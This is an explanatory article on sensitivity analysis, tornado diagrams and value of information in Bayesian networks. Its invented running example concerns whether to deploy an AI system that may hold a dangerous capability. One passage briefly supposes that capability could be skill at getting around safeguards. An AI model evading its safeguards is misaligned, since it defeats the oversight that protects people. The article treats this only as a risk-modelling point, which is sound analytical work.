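# Sensitivity analysis and value of information for Bayesian network risk estimates

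## What a Bayesian network's risk figure rests on

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are uncertain variables. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the states of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. Analysts use these networks to combine many judgements, some from data and some from experts, into the probability of a single outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised them as a language for probabilistic reasoning, and people working in medical diagnosis, fault detection and insurance adopted them.

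Sensitivity analysis measures how much a Bayesian network's output changes when an input changes. The value of information, an idea from decision theory, is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Both are useful to anyone reviewing a risk estimate, because a network with forty inputs still produces one number, and that number alone doesn't show whether it depends on all forty or on two. The problem now comes up for AI as well, since *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's risk is too high.

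### A small network with invented numbers

Suppose a developer must decide whether to deploy an AI system. The example and all its numbers are invented. Four variables matter, each with two states. The system either has a dangerous capability or lacks it. An evaluation before release either flags the capability or does not. A safeguard around the system either works or fails. Harm either follows or does not.

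Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, advises modellers to draw arcs from causes to their immediate effects, which almost always gives a valid network. Here that means drawing arcs from capability to evaluation, from capability to harm, and from safeguard to harm. The modeller adds the probabilities last, after drawing the arcs.

| Parameter | Probability that... | Best estimate | Plausible range |
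|---|---|---|---|
| c | the capability is present | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| d | the evaluation flags the capability, if present | 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| a | the evaluation raises a false alarm, if the capability is absent | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| g | the safeguard fails | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| h | harm follows, if the capability is present and the safeguard fails | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| r | harm follows, if the capability is present and the safeguard works | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.05 |

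If the capability is absent, the probability of harm is 0 whatever the safeguard does. A number's plausible range is the interval in which the analyst thinks it lies, and the analyst judges this range separately from the best estimate.

Each of the six is a parameter, which Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013) define in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* as a single table entry that gives the probability of one value of a node for one combination of its parents' values. The probabilities for each combination must sum to one, so an analyst who changes one entry must also change others for the same combination. Raising d from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore halves the chance that the evaluation misses an existing capability, from 0.20 to 0.10.

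### What the missing arcs do

Four two-state variables can combine in sixteen ways, so a full description of them would take fifteen separate probabilities (the sixteenth follows from the rest). Because some pairs of variables have no arc between them, the network needs only eight, including the two zeros for harm without the capability. A missing arc represents a conditional independence, meaning that one variable gives no further information about another once certain other variables are known. Because of these independencies, the probability of any complete combination is the product of one entry from each table. For example, the probability that the capability is present, the evaluation misses it, the safeguard fails and harm follows is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.002.

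An analyst can tell which variables are independent from the drawing alone, using a test called d-separation. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes it as a check on whether the known variables block every path of influence between two others. In the example, evaluation and harm connect only through capability, so someone who already knew for certain that the capability was present would learn nothing more about harm from the evaluation.

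Paths behave differently where two arrows meet at the same node. Capability and safeguard both point to harm, and they are independent until someone observes whether harm occurred. Suppose the developer deployed the system without any evaluation and no harm followed. If the safeguard worked, the absence of harm is only weak evidence that the system lacks the capability, and the probability of the capability falls from 0.20 to 0.198. If the safeguard failed, the probability falls to 0.11.

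### From the tables to the headline

If the capability is present, the probability of harm after a failed safeguard is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the probability of harm despite a working one is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, for a total of 0.059. Before the evaluation, the probability that the capability is present is 0.20, so P(harm) = 0.20 × 0.059 = 0.0118.

Now the evaluation comes back clean. An observed value of this kind is a finding, or evidence, and the network updates on it by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is easiest with a thousand imaginary systems. Two hundred have the capability, and the evaluation misses 40 of them. Eight hundred lack it, and after 40 false alarms 760 come back clean. That makes 800 clean results, of which 40 hide a dangerous capability, so P(capability | clean) = 40/800 = 0.05. (The vertical bar means "given".)

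The figure of 0.059 carries over unchanged, because the evaluation has no arc to the safeguard or to harm. The headline estimate, the number that a risk report on this system would lead with, is therefore P(harm | clean) = 0.05 × 0.059 = 0.00295, or about three in a thousand. In symbols:

P(harm | clean) = [c(1 − d) / (c(1 − d) + (1 − c)(1 − a))] × [gh + (1 − g)r]

The first bracket is the probability that the capability is present despite the clean result, and the second is the probability of harm if it is present.

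Suppose deployment brings a gain of 1, harm a loss of 200, and delay a value of 0, in any common unit. Deploying then has an expected value of 1 − 200 × P(harm), which is positive as long as the probability of harm is below the decision threshold of 1/200, or 0.005. At the headline figure of 0.00295, the expected value is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, and the developer should deploy. At the earlier figure of 0.0118, it would have been −1.36. The decision thus depends on a single clean result and on how much that result should lower the estimated probability of harm.

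### Where a reviewer can disagree

A reviewer might think 0.80 too generous a detection rate for the evaluation. Doubt about a parameter is the easiest kind to handle, since the reviewer can put in another number and recalculate. Most such disagreements don't matter. As Heckerman points out, hardly anyone can say that their probability is 0.601 and not 0.599, but decisions are rarely sensitive to differences of that size. Here the headline could rise by about 70% before the decision changed. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) showed that an analyst can tell from the graph alone whether a node's parameters could affect the answer to a given query. For example, d and a have no effect on the probability of harm before the evaluation, but they do after a clean result. For the parameters that could affect the answer, the sensitivity function, which is the headline written as a function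 of one parameter, gives the size of the effect.

A reviewer can accept the detection rate d, which describes how often evaluations of this sort catch the capability, and still doubt the finding that this particular evaluation of this system came back clean. The developer might have tested an earlier version of the system, or somebody might have misread the log. The calculation above treats the clean result as hard evidence, which *Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) defines as evidence that a node definitely has a particular value. Soft evidence instead shifts the probabilities of a node's states without settling which one is true. A related kind that is important in practice is "virtual evidence", a term *Distributed Revision of Belief Commitment in Multi-Hypothesis Interpretations* (2013) uses for a judgement based on observations that nobody has disclosed. An example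 is a developer's assurance that its own testers found nothing, with no test records attached.

A reviewer may also doubt an arc or, more often, the absence of one. With no arc from capability to safeguard, the safeguard fails one time in ten whether or not the system is dangerous. That is a strong claim if the dangerous capability is skill at getting around safeguards. Adding the arc would give the safeguard's table two entries instead of one. In this example, only the entry for a dangerous system would affect the headline figure, since a harmless system causes no harm even if the safeguard fails. A reviewer could therefore reach the right headline figure by changing g alone, but only if they knew that g must be the failure rate for dangerous systems. Even a careful measurement on ordinary systems would give the wrong value.

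The risk figure also depends on the choice of variables. The network has no node for a thief who copies the system and removes the safeguard, and no route to harm except through this one capability. It also has no intermediate states, such as a capability that is present but unreliable. Jackson and colleagues warn about this last simplification in models of AI cyber risk, and one of the validity checks they propose is to ask whether key variables are missing. Heckerman puts choosing the variables before setting any arc or number, and admits that it has no clean solution. This doubt is the hardest to address by calculation, because changing the existing tables can't reveal a variable that nobody thought of.

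Other fields make similar distinctions. For probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) divides lack of knowledge into uncertainty about parameters, about the model and about its completeness. *Don't know, can't know* (Spiegelhalter and Riesch, 2011) goes further on completeness and separates the inadequacies that modellers acknowledge from the ones they are unaware of. Neither scheme has a separate category for the finding. That would be a serious gap in the running example, where the clean result lowers the risk from more than twice the threshold to well below it.

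### Uncertainty about events and about parameters

The headline of 0.00295 already expresses uncertainty. It says nothing, though, about how sure anyone is of the numbers behind it.

Uncertainty about an event is uncertainty about which state a node is in, such as whether the safeguard will fail or whether harm will follow. Uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about a number in a table, such as whether the safeguard's failure rate is really 0.10. This distinction only loosely matches the one engineers draw between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness and which no study of the system can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about an event can be of either kind. The safeguard may well fail at random, but the capability is either in the system already or it isn't, so the 0.20 for c reflects only lack of knowledge. Heckerman describes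 a Bayesian probability as a person's degree of belief, and on that view a network can hold both kinds of probability.

Two assessors can agree on g = 0.10 but differ in how certain they are of the rate. Suppose the first has watched thousands of trials and is sure of it, while the second has seen none and thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. The headline probability of harm would be 0.00099 at the lower rate and 0.00491 at the higher one, which average to 0.00295. Both assessors therefore report the same probability of harm, and they should make the same choice for a single deployment. Their estimates diverge when they get new evidence. After one observed failure, the first assessor still gives the next trial a 0.10 probability of failure, while the second now puts a probability of 0.9 on the higher rate and gives the next trial a 0.164 probability of failure.

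In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013, first presented in 1987), Pearl compares an ordinary coin with one minted in a crooked gambler's basement. He gives both a 50% chance of heads, but there is a 10% chance that the gambler's coin has a 0.6 probability of heads and a 10% chance that it has a 0.4 probability. Pearl argues that being unsure of a probability means knowing of other fairly likely events that would change it if true. He concludes that nobody needs a separate theory of probabilities of probabilities, because a causal model already contains those events. Henry Kyburg reached a similar result in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), where he showed that an ordinary joint distribution can always replace higher-order probabilities.

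The running example fits Pearl's account up to a point. After the clean result, there is a 95% chance that the capability is absent, in which case the probability of harm is 0. There is a 4.5% chance that it is present behind a working safeguard, where the probability of harm is 0.01, and a 0.5% chance that it is present and the safeguard fails, where the probability is 0.50. The headline figure is the weighted average of these three probabilities. But the spread among them reflects only uncertainty about events. The network has no node for whether the safeguard is worse than the tests suggested, so it leaves out the second assessor's doubt about g. Pearl is right that the modeller could add such a node, but until somebody does, the plausible ranges have to come from outside the network.

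The headline figure of 0.00295 is still exactly the probability the analyst should hold if each best estimate is the mean of what the analyst believes about that parameter and the doubts about different parameters are independent. But it doesn't show how easily new information could change it. In *Handling uncertainty*, Spiegelhalter (2013) attributes people's discomfort with some risk figures to this omission, and gives the hunt for Osama bin Laden as an example. The CIA's deputy director told President Obama that he would not have put the probability that bin Laden was in the compound above 60% even if a human source had placed him there. Obama later complained of getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

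In the invented network, the headline risk is about 0.000013 when every parameter is at the favourable end of its plausible range. When every parameter is at the unfavourable end, the risk is about 0.106, some eight thousand times higher, and deployment has an expected value of roughly −20. All six estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but the threshold of 0.005 lies well inside that range. A reviewer who has only the headline figure cannot tell which of the six estimates would have to be wrong, or by how much, before the developer ought to delay.

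## Importance measures and tornado diagrams, from the 1960s

Long before anyone used Bayesian networks, reliability engineers ranked the parts of a system by their contribution to its failure. A nuclear plant has thousands of pumps, valves and switches, and its risk assessment combines their failure rates into the frequency of an accident. An operator who can closely inspect only some of these parts needs to know which ones matter most. The statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed a measure of a part's importance in 1969, and nuclear engineers added others over the next fifteen years.

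Four of these importance measures became standard. They compare the current risk with the risk if one component had certainly failed, or if it could never fail. In the running example, the current risk after a clean evaluation is the headline figure of 0.00295. The probability of harm would be 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 if the safeguard had certainly failed, and 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 if it could never fail.

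| Measure | Definition | Value for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Risk with the component failed, minus risk with it working | 0.025 − 0.0005 = 0.0245 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | Share of the current risk that would disappear if the component never failed | (0.00295 − 0.0005) / 0.00295 = 0.83 |
| Risk achievement worth | Risk with the component failed, divided by current risk | 0.025 / 0.00295 = 8.5 |
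| Risk reduction worth | Current risk, divided by risk with the component working | 0.00295 / 0.0005 = 5.9 |

Fussell-Vesely importance equals one minus the reciprocal of risk reduction worth, so the two measures contain the same information. Both show how much improving a component could reduce risk. Risk achievement worth shows how much risk would rise without the component, which is more useful for deciding what to protect. Birnbaum importance, which here is also the slope of the headline estimate with respect to g, doesn't depend on how often the component fails.

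If engineers improve the safeguard until it fails only one time in a hundred, the headline risk estimate falls to 0.000745 and Birnbaum importance stays at 0.0245. Fussell-Vesely importance drops to 0.33, because most of the possible improvement has already happened, while risk achievement worth rises to about 34, because the developer now has much more to lose if the safeguard fails. A reviewer who asks whether the safeguard is important can therefore get opposite answers from Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, even when both are calculated correctly.

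Engineers also define Fussell-Vesely importance slightly differently, as the share of the risk that comes from cases in which the component has failed. For the safeguard, that share is 85%, compared with 83% in the table, because some of those harms would have happened even if the safeguard had worked.

The clean evaluation changes only one of the four measures. It reduces Birnbaum importance from 0.098 to a quarter of that value. The other three are ratios, and they stay the same because the clean result reduces the risk by the same factor whether the safeguard works or not. A reviewer who sees only the ratios can't tell whether the safeguard dominates a large risk or a negligible one.

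An analyst can compute the same measures for the capability. Its risk achievement worth is 0.059/0.00295 = 20, its Fussell-Vesely importance is 1, and its risk reduction worth is infinite, because harm cannot occur in the network without the capability. The infinite value follows from the modeller's choice of variables, so it is not evidence that removing this one capability would make a real system harmless.

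None of the four measures accounts for uncertainty about the failure rate. The two assessors who agreed on g = 0.10 but differed in how sure they were would calculate the same four numbers. The measures also give little information about the evaluation's detection rate, because it is a number in a table and not a component that works or fails.

### What regulators ask analysts to show

US nuclear plants commonly treat a component as a candidate for special attention if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. The safeguard is well above both cut-offs, but almost anything in a four-node network would be, because the industry chose them for models with thousands of components.

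Ranking components doesn't address doubts about the model itself. The NRC still lists the 2017 revision of its uncertainty guidance as the latest. *Treatment of uncertainties associated with PRAs in risk-informed decision making*, a conference summary of that guidance, describes the aim as understanding how uncertainties affect the results and addressing them in the context of the decision. The regulator expects "appropriate consideration of uncertainty" in both the analysis and the interpretation of its findings. In US nuclear practice, an assumption is "key" if a reasonable alternative could change the decision. Analysts check this by rerunning the model with the alternative and comparing the result with the regulator's acceptance guideline.

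The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the European Union, published guidance on uncertainty analysis in 2018. The Authority asks assessors to state in every assessment which sources of uncertainty they have identified and to describe the combined effect of those sources on the conclusion. Sensitivity analysis helps assessors find which sources contribute most and where more work would be worthwhile.

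The nuclear test is more useful for the running example because it refers to a decision. An assumption can move the headline estimate a long way without being key, as long as the estimate stays on the same side of the threshold. Applying the test requires a range of reasonable values for each input, which the importance measures don't use.

### Building a tornado diagram

Decision analysts started from those ranges. In the 1960s Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, described a first stage of analysis in which the analyst varies each input separately and sets aside those that hardly affect the result. A tornado diagram charts the results of this exercise. TreeAge's *Running Tornado diagrams for CE models*, part of the manual for a decision-analysis program, describes it as "a consolidated set of one-way sensitivity analyses". Each input has a horizontal bar spanning the results it can produce,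 and the bars run from widest at the top to narrowest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

GoldSim's *Sensitivity Analysis*, the manual page for a simulation program, describes the procedure. The software runs the model with one variable at its lower bound, central value and upper bound while holding the others at their central values, then does the same for the next variable. For the running example, the analyst keeps the clean evaluation fixed and recalculates the headline at both ends of each parameter's plausible range. The last column shows the results when each parameter is instead moved 10% up and down from its best estimate.

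| Parameter | Headline at low end of range | Headline at high end of range | Bar width | Bar width with ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (capability present) | 0.00065 | 0.01026 | 0.0096 | 0.00070 |
| g (safeguard fails) | 0.00099 | 0.00785 | 0.0069 | 0.00049 |
| d (evaluation detects capability) | 0.00686 | 0.00077 | 0.0061 | 0.00224 |
| h (harm if safeguard fails) | 0.00145 | 0.00445 | 0.0030 | 0.00050 |
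| r (harm if safeguard works) | 0.00255 | 0.00475 | 0.0022 | 0.00009 |
| a (false alarm) | 0.00284 | 0.00347 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |

When each parameter varies over its plausible range, the bars for c, g and d cross the decision threshold of 0.005. These are the key assumptions in the sense used in nuclear risk assessment, because each has a value the analyst considers plausible that would reverse the decision to deploy. The false-alarm rate, a, has little effect on the estimate, so a reviewer with only an hour for this model should use it to check other parameters.

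Bar width is an imperfect way to rank the inputs, however. The bar for h is wider than the bar for r, but r gets closer to the threshold because most of its bar lies on the unfavourable side of the headline estimate, which matters much more to someone deciding whether to deploy. A vertical line at the threshold shows how close each bar comes.

The order also depends on how the analyst chose the ranges. If the upper end for g had been 0.42 rather than 0.30, the safeguard would have ranked first instead of the capability. An input will therefore rank higher if the expert gives a cautious worst case and lower if the expert is overconfident. The analyst should ask for the same kind of range every time, such as one the expert is 90% sure contains the true value, and should print each range beside its bar.

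### What a bar can represent

Many published tornado diagrams don't use plausible ranges. The simplest alternative is to move every input by the same percentage, as in the last column of the table. With ±10%, the detection rate d rises from third place to first and the safeguard falls from second to fourth. No bar reaches the threshold, and the highest headline is about 0.0040. A reviewer who saw only this version could reasonably conclude that no single mistake would change the decision.

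That conclusion would be wrong, because the 10% change isn't based on how uncertain each number is. The analyst thinks c could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50, but the uniform sweep varies it only from 0.18 to 0.22. For a quantity measured thousands of times, 10% might be far too much. Since the chart uses the same percentage for both, a reader can't tell which bars would be longer if the ranges matched the actual uncertainty.

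Varying every input by the same percentage has a second problem when the inputs are probabilities, because the result depends on which of two complementary probabilities the modeller wrote down. The table gives the safeguard's failure rate as 0.10, so a 10% change moves it by 0.01. Another modeller might give its success rate, 0.90, instead. A 10% change then moves the success rate to 0.81 or 0.99, and the failure rate to 0.19 or 0.01. The safeguard's bar grows from 0.0005 to 0.0044 and moves to the top of the chart, and its upper end crosses the threshold, although the system and the evidence are the same.

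An analyst can also set each parent of the harm node to each of its states in turn. The capability's bar then runs from 0 if the capability is absent to 0.059 if it is present. The safeguard's bar runs from 0.0005 to 0.025, and its width is the Birnbaum importance. This version is useful for questions about the effect of an action, such as how much the risk would fall if the developer could guarantee a working safeguard. It represents uncertainty poorly, since nobody thinks the safeguard's failure rate might be 0 or 1. It also omits d and a.

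Software packages differ in which of these they draw. TreeAge bases each parameter's bar on that parameter's own uncertainty range, and GoldSim likewise uses lower and upper bounds. *Tornado charts*, a manual page for the modelling program Analytica, describes two options. Users can vary every input by the same percentage, for instance to 90% and 110% of its value, or move each input between two percentiles of its own distribution, such as the 10th and 90th. Vensim, a program for simulating systems over time, uses runs at plus and minus 10% and lets users choose what the bar length measures, with options including the mean absolute deviation from the base run and the variance. Two charts of the same model can therefore look alike but rank the inputs differently, and readers can't tell why if the caption is only "tornado diagram".

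### A published example from cybersecurity

*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (Abdelmagid, Ezell and McShane, 2026) presents a network for small and medium-sized businesses in the United States. Zero trust is a security approach that checks every request for access, even from inside the company. One half of the network estimates whether a business will manage to adopt zero trust, given its budget, staff and existing systems. The other half follows four kinds of attack through the company's servers, email, devices and paper records to a possible data breach. In the base case, the probability of a breach is 71% and the final risk node is at 63%.

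They ran the sensitivity analysis in GeNIe, a program for Bayesian networks, and drew tornado diagrams for five nodes. For the risk node, data encryption and role-based access control (giving employees only the access their job requires) ranked highest among the security measures, and credential-based attacks, which use stolen credentials such as passwords, ranked highest among the attacks. For the node representing financial barriers to adoption, the cost of zero trust ranked first, a limited budget second and poor budget estimation last.

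Abdelmagid and colleagues don't state how far they moved each input. They report that the probability of financial barriers rises from 0.603 to 0.737 when cost shifts from low to high, but these figures are exactly 10% below and above 0.67, the network's starting probability that costs are high. The range they give for the top-ranked organisational barrier, the lack of a security analyst, is 0.612 to 0.748, which is 10% either side of that input's starting value of 0.68. In both cases, they appear to have reported the input's range as the output's range.

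The published parameters are detailed enough to check this. The financial node uses a "noisy-OR" rule, under which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and a small "leak" covers causes outside the model. The probability of no financial barrier is therefore one factor for the leak times one factor for each cause:

P(financial barriers) = 1 − 0.972 × (1 − 0.32 × 0.707) × (1 − 0.67 × 0.658) × (1 − 0.46 × 0.179) ≈ 0.61

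The three brackets stand for limited budget, cost and poor budget estimation, and each multiplies the probability of the cause by the strength of its link. The result agrees with the published 61%. Moving budget estimation by 10% either way gives 0.611 to 0.618, which exactly matches the output range in the paper, so the sweep was almost certainly ±10%. Doing the same for cost gives about 0.58 to 0.64, less than half the width of the published range. Switching cost from low to high would move the node from 0.31 to 0.76. Correcting the range doesn't change the ranking, but the published top bar is the wrong size whether it is read as a 10% change or as a full switch from low to high.

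The larger problem is that a 10% sweep ignores how strong the evidence is for each input. The starting probability for a limited budget, 0.32, comes from a survey of 500 businesses, and the paper's distribution for it puts 95% of the probability between about 0.28 and 0.36. A 10% sweep covers most of that range. For single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many services, there was no solid figure for small businesses. The paper gives it a starting value of 0.20 and a distribution that runs from about 0.03 to 0.48, but the sweep covers only 0.18 to 0.22.

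The starting probabilities for the two top-ranked security measures also rest on thin evidence. Abdelmagid and colleagues found no reliable data on how many small businesses use role-based access control, so they assumed 0.51 based on market reports. For encryption, the surveys they cite suggest that 17% to 30% of small businesses use it systematically. They chose 0.30 to include partial encryption, and a sweep from 0.27 to 0.33 overlaps the survey range only between 0.27 and 0.30. The paper documents its sources and distributions at length, but GeNIe received single values for the starting probabilities, so their distributions could not influence the charts.

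The strengths of the links are also uncertain. For the link from cost to financial barriers, the paper's simulations give a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.90. Moving the strength across that interval raises the probability of financial barriers from 0.47 to 0.72, about four times the effect of moving the cost input by 10%. The published rankings list only variables, so they don't show that uncertainty about this link matters more than the input at the top of the chart.

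This method gives rare causes short bars almost automatically. Phishing accounts for 48 of the 1,486 incidents in the data, and its starting probability is 3.3%. The 10% sweep moves that probability by about a third of a percentage point either way, and phishing ranks last among the attacks. The same paper cites an estimate from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that phishing is behind more than 90% of successful cyberattacks. The two figures measure different things, because an attack that begins with a phishing email can be recorded in the data as a stolen credential. That is a good reason to give phishing a much wider range than 10%, which might have kept it from ranking last.

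A small business that doesn't encrypt its data wants to know how far the risk would fall if it started. Abdelmagid and colleagues answer questions of this kind in a separate analysis that switches inputs fully on, which is more useful to a business than the tornado diagram. Turning on all four groups of controls cuts the risk from 63% to 40%. Turning on six financial and organisational barriers, which the paper describes as amplifiers of risk, raises it by only two percentage points, to 65%.

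### Changes in more than one input

The main objection to tornado diagrams, even with well-chosen ranges, is that each bar moves one input and holds the rest at their best estimates, when several estimates can be wrong at once. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) argues that most sensitivity analysis of Bayesian networks has this limitation and so gives "only a partial picture of the system's robustness". In the running example, neither h nor r alone can raise the headline above 0.005, but if both are at the top of their ranges, it reaches 0.00625 and the developer should delay.

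Defenders of the diagram usually reply that it is a first step. In the documentation for its Crystal Ball forecasting software, Oracle recommends the chart for quickly screening variables, while accepting that testing each variable separately removes the effects of the others. Varying one parameter at a time is also practical. In *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues explain that analysts vary one parameter, or two at most, because larger combinations take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret. Few people could read a chart of six parameters varied together, though a manager can understand six separate bars in a minute.

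The reply is sound for inputs with long bars, which deserve attention whatever values the other inputs take, but it is a weaker reason to drop inputs with short bars. An analyst who used the threshold to screen the running example would keep c, g and d and fix the other three, including h and r, at their best estimates. The analysis would then miss the combination of h and r that reverses the decision.

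## The value of information for a decision, from 1966 to influence diagrams

A tornado bar that crosses the decision threshold shows that a plausible value of one input would reverse the decision, but not how likely that value is or how much the developer would lose by acting without knowing it. The value of information accounts for both, so it is the most a decision-maker should pay for an answer. It is zero if no possible answer would change the choice.

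The idea of valuing information for a decision comes from business. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out how much a manager should spend on sampling before a decision such as whether to accept a batch of parts with an unknown share of defects. In 1966 Ronald Howard, whose screening method led to tornado diagrams, published *Information Value Theory*. His example was a construction company bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company is unsure of its own costs and its rivals' bids, and Howard asked what it should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid.

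For example, suppose the company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The best bid is then 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the rival bid would add another 27/96, because the company could bid just below it. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values, because a company that knows both never wins a contract at a loss.

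### Perfect, partial and sample information

In the formulas below, θ stands for everything uncertain, k for an option, and U(k, θ) for the value of choosing k when θ is the truth. E is an average over what remains uncertain, and max means choosing the best option.

EVPI = E[max U(k, θ)] − max E[U(k, θ)]

This is the expected value of perfect information. The decision-maker learns the truth before choosing in the first term and after choosing in the second. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the difference equals the expected opportunity loss of acting now, which is the average amount by which the action that looks best today falls short of the best action in hindsight.

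Hardly anyone can learn everything, so analysts more often want the value of learning one input, or one group of inputs, exactly. If φ is that part of θ, the expected value of partial perfect information is:

EVPPI(φ) = E over φ of [max E[U(k, θ) | φ]] − max E[U(k, θ)]

A real study gives an imperfect result z, such as a count of failures in ten trials. The expected value of sample information is:

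EVSI = E over z of [max E[U(k, θ) | z]] − max E[U(k, θ)]

None of the three can be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the information. A study that provides information only about φ can't be worth more than the EVPPI of φ, which can't exceed the EVPI.

With two options and a breakeven point, Raiffa and Schlaifer reduce the calculation to the average distance by which the truth falls on the wrong side of that point. In the running example, deploying is worth 1 − 200p, where p is the probability of harm, and delaying is worth 0. If the developer would deploy without further information, then:

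Value of information = 200 × average of max(p − 0.005, 0)

Here p is the probability of harm after the developer hears the answer. The formula therefore weights the part of a tornado bar beyond the threshold by its probability.

The evaluation provided sample information. Without it, the developer would have delayed. A clean result has a probability of 0.8 and raises the expected value of deployment to 0.41. A flag has a probability of 0.2, and the developer still delays. The evaluation was therefore worth 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.328 before it was run. A perfect test for the capability would have been worth 0.8, because the developer could have deployed every harmless system and gained 1 each time. The actual evaluation was worth about two-fifths of that.

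After the clean result the developer intends to deploy, so further information is valuable only if it could prevent a bad deployment. The capability is still present with probability 0.05, and if it is, the probability of harm is 0.059. Learning whether it is present is worth 200 × 0.05 × (0.059 − 0.005) = 0.54. Learning whether the safeguard will fail is worth 200 × 0.10 × (0.025 − 0.005) = 0.40.

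Learning both whether the capability is present and whether the safeguard works is worth 0.54, the same as learning about the capability alone. If the capability is absent, the developer should deploy whether or not the safeguard works. If it is present, the developer should delay even with a working safeguard, because the remaining probability of harm is 0.01, twice the threshold. Learning about the safeguard is therefore useful only to someone who doesn't know whether the capability is present. A reviewer who added the two separate values would get 0.94, more than perfect knowledge of the whole network could be worth.

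That upper limit is 0.587, the value of knowing in advance whether harm would follow deployment. Knowing this would let the developer avoid a loss of 199 with probability 0.00295.

### Adding the decision to the network

A Bayesian network does not represent choices or their payoffs. Howard and his colleagues introduced influence diagrams in the 1970s to represent both. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (Dittmer and Jensen, 2013, first presented in 1997) describes an influence diagram as a Bayesian network with decision variables and a utility function added. By convention, ovals are uncertain variables, rectangles are decisions and diamonds are values. An arc into an uncertain variable means the same as in a Bayesian network, but an arc into a decision means that the decision-maker knows the parent's state before choosing.

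In the running example, the analyst adds a rectangle for the decision to deploy or delay and a diamond for the payoff. An arc runs from the evaluation to the decision, and two more run from the decision and harm to the payoff. Capability has no arc to the decision because the developer must choose without knowing whether the capability is present.

The value of learning about the capability is then the gain from adding that missing arc. Zhang, Qi and Poole (2013, first presented in 1993) define the value of perfect information this way in *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams*. The analyst solves the diagram, adds the arc, solves it again and subtracts the first value from the second. Their example is an oil prospector who must decide whether to drill before knowing the state of the market. The value of perfect market information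 is the most he should pay an expert to predict that state.

The new arc mustn't create a loop. Dittmer and Jensen give the example of a farmer who can't observe a fungus attack in May before deciding whether to spray in April, because spraying affects the attack. Harm raises the same problem, since no harm can follow if the developer doesn't deploy. The solution is to define the variable as whether harm *would* follow if the developer deployed. That is already settled, or at least outside the developer's control, when the developer decides. The limit of 0.587 relies on this definition.

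Careless definitions can produce wrong values of information as well as loops. *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 2013, first presented in 1994) gives the example of a space agency that can send a lander to Mars or Venus, with a 60% chance of success at either. A Mars landing is worth 50 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, while a Venus landing is worth 100 or −10, so Venus is the better choice, with an expected value of 56. If success is defined as a single outcome shared by both planets, perfect information is worth 8. But a landing could fail on Venus and succeed on Mars. Ezawa allows for this with a joint distribution in which the two outcomes usually agree, and the value rises to 9.84. If the two outcomes were independent, it would be 17.6.

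### Algorithms of the 1990s

Solving an influence diagram twice for every variable was slow on the computers of the time. Zhang and colleagues observed that the original diagram and the one with the added arc are almost identical, so most of the second calculation repeats the first. Their method divides a diagram into sections between successive decisions, stores the results for each section and reuses those that the added arc doesn't affect.

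Ezawa wanted a measure for each possible answer. His value of evidence is the expected value of the decision problem after a particular finding, minus its expected value before. For the running example after the clean evaluation, where the starting value is 0.41, it gives:

| Finding | Probability | Best action | Expected value | Value of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability absent | 0.95 | Deploy | 1.00 | +0.59 |
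| Capability present | 0.05 | Delay | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Safeguard will work | 0.90 | Deploy | 0.90 | +0.49 |
| Safeguard will fail | 0.10 | Delay | 0.00 | −0.41 |

Bad news has a negative value of evidence because it reveals that the situation is worse than the developer thought, although hearing it is still better than deploying without knowing it. Weighting each row by its probability and summing gives the value of information again, 0.54 for the capability and 0.40 for the safeguard. Ezawa calls the highest value for each variable its value of control, the gain from being able to choose its state. Guaranteeing a working safeguard would be worth 0.49, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of whether it will work, because a forecast lets the developer avoid a failure only by giving up the deployment. A developer choosing between a better safeguard and a better test of the existing one needs both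 figures.

Poh and Horvitz (2013, first presented in 1996) found in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* that the graph alone is sometimes enough to rank variables by the value of learning them. If neither X nor Y depends on the decision, and learning Y would reveal nothing more about the payoff once the decision-maker knows X, then perfect information about X is worth at least as much as perfect information about Y. In the running example, before the evaluation is run, a perfect test for the capability is therefore worth at least as much as the evaluation, whatever numbers the tables contain. The values of 0.8 and 0.328 are consistent with this. The graph alone isn't enough to rank capability against safeguard, because knowing either one doesn't make the other irrelevant to harm. The method gives only a partial ordering, but with it an analyst may not need to estimate probabilities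 for variables that matter less.

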